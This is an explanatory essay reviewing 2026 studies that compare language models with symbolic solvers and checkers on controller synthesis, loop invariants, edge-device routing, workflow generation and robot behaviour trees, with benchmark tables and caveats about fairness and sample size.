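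### Was the contest fair?

The hardware favoured the language models. Qwen ran on a powerful GPU and GPT-5 on OpenAI's servers, while the symbolic tools used ordinary processors.

Other choices held the models back. GPT-5 had only one try, at a medium reasoning setting with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and on 72 of the controllers it reached that limit without giving an answer. Qwen received no feedback, and its 516 answers for one recursive function contained only two different programs.

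The results also depended on the output language. The controller results in the table are for SMV, a language for describing state machines. When the models had to write numbered logic gates instead, GPT-5 solved 150 tasks and Qwen solved 4.

A smaller asymmetry was in how the comparison counted controllers that the verifier could not finish checking. The symbolic tool got credit for 42 of these because its method guarantees correctness, while GPT-5 got no credit for its 41. Even if all 41 were correct, GPT-5's total would be only 270.

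Egolf and colleagues wanted to know what language models can do on their own, and their design suits that question. But someone who only wants a working program could use both a language model and a symbolic tool. GPT-5 solved ten function tasks that the symbolic tool missed, and between them, the three systems solved 147 of the 148.

### A newer model overtakes the symbolic search

Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reversed the result for controllers. It used all 1,586 specifications from the same competition, including those that no controller can satisfy. For these, the models had to write an opponent that defeats every possible controller. The models wrote Verilog, a widely used hardware language, and received a counterexample after a failed check.

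| System | First try | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| Best symbolic tool | 1,297 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 beat the best symbolic tool on its first try, although the competition gives tools up to an hour per specification. Much of its success depended on reasoning before it answered. With reasoning switched off, it solved 123 specifications. At the medium setting it solved 1,287, slightly fewer than the symbolic tool. The earlier study ran GPT-5 at the medium setting, so GPT-5 may have missed many solutions that it would have found with more reasoning.

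This result supports Sutton's argument with respect to the search, because a general-purpose model did better than symbolic algorithms that researchers had refined for decades.

But a symbolic checker still had to prove each solution correct before it counted. Checking has become the bottleneck, since many of the remaining specifications are unsolved only because the checker ran out of time. A faster checker could become more valuable as models improve.

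The counterexamples added 162 solutions for Gemini and 75 for the stronger GPT-5.5. Both models recovered about two-fifths of their first-try failures, but GPT-5.5 had fewer to correct. There was no comparison with retries without feedback, so part of the gain may come from having two more tries.

The models could also attempt tasks that the symbolic tools can't. One task was to write a single circuit that works for any number of connected devices, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. In about 36 of 57 cases, GPT-5.5 wrote a circuit that passed for every number of devices tested. No automatic checker can confirm in general that such a circuit works for all numbers, so passing these tests doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

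Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote circuits from descriptions in ordinary words. On 57 hard cases, it met the correct specification in about 32. When it first translated the description into logic, about 34 circuits met the translated specification, but only about 26 of those provably met the correct one. An office that let a model write both a workflow and the formula for checking it would also risk getting a workflow that passes the check but doesn't do what the office wanted.

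### Help that a strong model doesn't need

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much symbolic help adds for models of different strengths. It tested five open models on finding loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program goes round a loop. In one of the programs, x starts at 1 and y can start with any value. While x is at most 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then raises x by 1. The task is to prove that y is below 10 at the end.

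Before calling a model, software compares every variable with the other variables and with the numbers in the program. It keeps the comparisons that a verifier can prove, such as x ≥ 1. These comparisons aren't enough to complete the proof, so the software adds them to the model's prompt.

Suppose the model then proposes "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The whole statement is wrong because y can start with any value. The software splits it at the "and", rejects y = 0 and keeps the rest. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y = 11 must hold and y can't be more than 0, which completes the proof.

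The benchmark has 520 problems, of which 21 are impossible because the numbers grow too large for the computer's format. The table shows how many of the other 499 each model solved.

| Model | Without symbolic help | With symbolic help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | 3 |

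The weakest models gained the most, although GPT-OSS-20B gained more than the weaker Qwen2.5-32B. The figures with help are the best of three runs, while those without help come from a single run. Using the average of the three runs, the gain is 29 problems for Llama and only one each for Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Pirzada and colleagues treat differences of fewer than ten problems as only indicative.

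The symbolic step solved 75 problems without calling a model, but GPT-OSS-120B could derive the same simple facts on its own. Choosing a better model also mattered more than adding the step. With symbolic help, GPT-OSS-120B solved 89 more problems than Llama.

The experiment measured only the value of giving a model proven facts and salvaging the good parts of its answers. Every version used the verifier, so the small gains for strong models don't mean that these models could do without symbolic checking.

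Some symbolic feedback may help only when the model is capable. When Pirzada and colleagues put the verifier's full counterexamples into the prompt, results did not improve and often got worse, especially for the smaller models. They suspect the longer prompts made the models lose track of useful information. The much stronger models in *Natural Synthesis* apparently could use such feedback.

### A router for small devices

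Some devices can't run a strong model. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) uses Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A router sorts questions before any reach the model. It replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 labels, such as "number", "operator" or "name", and a small state machine learned from examples recognises the pattern of labels. Arithmetic, algebra and logic questions go to exact solvers, and only word problems go to the model.

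The best competing method, Program-of-Thought, has the model write a Python program for every question. Another competing method was an agent that could call the same solvers but had to decide when to use them. The test had 100 questions, 25 of each type.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
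| Router, up to 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Program-of-Thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Agent with the same solvers | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |

About 21 points of the router's 26-point lead over Program-of-Thought come from logic questions, which Phi-4-mini could rarely turn into correct Python. A stronger model would probably translate many of them correctly, which would shrink the lead.

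Only the 30-token version of the router used less energy than Program-of-Thought, at about a third as much per question. The accurate version used about 50% more than Program-of-Thought because it let the model reason at length about the word problems.

The test is too small to give precise figures. Sadhu and colleagues calculate that a score of 96% on 25 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%. The router sorted all 100 questions correctly, but so did a set of hand-written rules. The questions came from collections with very different styles, which made them easy to tell apart.

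Sorting questions by type is harder when the types look alike. *SymbolLKG* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model choose a solver for each of 500 logic problems from five collections. The model chose correctly for 86% of the problems overall and for every problem in two of the collections. The Raspberry Pi test shows that an exact solver answers quickly and correctly once a question reaches it, but it is weak evidence of how often real questions would reach the right solver.

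### Training a small model on workflows

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of one task, is another way to build in knowledge. Sutton's argument applies to it too, even though fine-tuning isn't symbolic. In *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, ServiceNow researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on about 2,300 workflows and compared it with larger models given detailed instructions. All the models also received suggested steps from a search of the company's catalogue.

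The trained model's workflows were closer to the expected ones than those of the best large models, by 7.2% on 108 requests from expert users and by 12.4% on about 1,000 workflows from ten customers. For the 108 requests, 17.3% of GPT-4o's workflows had an obvious structural error, such as an "else" without an "if". But Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the same instructions as GPT-4o, made fewer such errors on those requests than the trained model did.

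The trained model was better at details specific to ServiceNow's system and at steps that users didn't state. For example, "lookup incident tasks and close them" needs a loop that the user doesn't mention. Gemini was better at workflows with explicit loops and parallel branches. General capability therefore helped more with structure, while training helped with the company's conventions.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and newer tests use different tasks. On *Chat2Workflow*, Gemini 3 Pro passed the validity checks 80.2% of the time without a repair loop. Repair loops added about five or six points for two other models. Structural errors therefore still occurred in April 2026, though the best models have improved since.

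*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, July 2026) compares structure and model strength more directly. In this robotics study, models turned spoken-style commands into behaviour trees, which are structured programs for robots. The models could look up the robot's skills and permitted operators, and the robot checked each tree before running it. In some tests, the models could also use templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn until the robot finds an object.

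Templates raised the success rate of the smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, from 50% to over 80%. They raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 90–93% to 96–97%, a smaller gain that still removed roughly half of its failures. Whether that justifies the work of writing templates depends on how serious a failure would be.

### What happens to each benefit

Help with syntax is the clearest example of a benefit that shrinks as models get stronger. On the protocol tasks, Qwen broke the required grammar in about 30% of its answers, while GPT-5 never did. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the grammar requirement, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks instead of 136, more than the symbolic tool's 140. An office can't always drop such a requirement, because its software may accept only certain functions. GPT-5 also still has trouble with unfamiliar notation, and 145 of its 343 answers in the logic-gate format had syntax errors.

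A stronger model should need less help finding functions in public software, but no less help finding a company's private functions. The company still has to supply a list of its private functions, though a strong model may need little more than that. In the robotics study, nearly all trees from both models passed the robot's check once the models could look up its skills.

It's unclear whether stronger models give more repeatable results. In the loop-invariant study, Llama's total ranged from 332 to 342 over three runs, while GPT-OSS-120B's ranged only from 428 to 431. But in *Natural Synthesis*, the stronger model varied more on the hardest controller specifications. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41 of 57 with a standard deviation of 2.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 38.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A workflow that runs as ordinary code avoids this variation unless it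 calls a model.

In direct measurements, compiled workflows have cost up to 98 times less per run than an agent. Falling prices could narrow that gap, but part of a strong model's ability comes from long reasoning, which takes time and tokens on every call. GPT-5.5 needed about four minutes for one difficult controller at its highest setting. That may be acceptable for writing a workflow once, but not for checking whether each invoice is over 5,000 euros.

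So far, the value of an inspectable record has mostly been argued rather than measured, and none of these comparisons tested whether auditors benefit from one. To test this, researchers could change the limit from 5,000 to 500 in some workflows and in some agents' instructions, then measure how many of the changes auditors find and how long they take.
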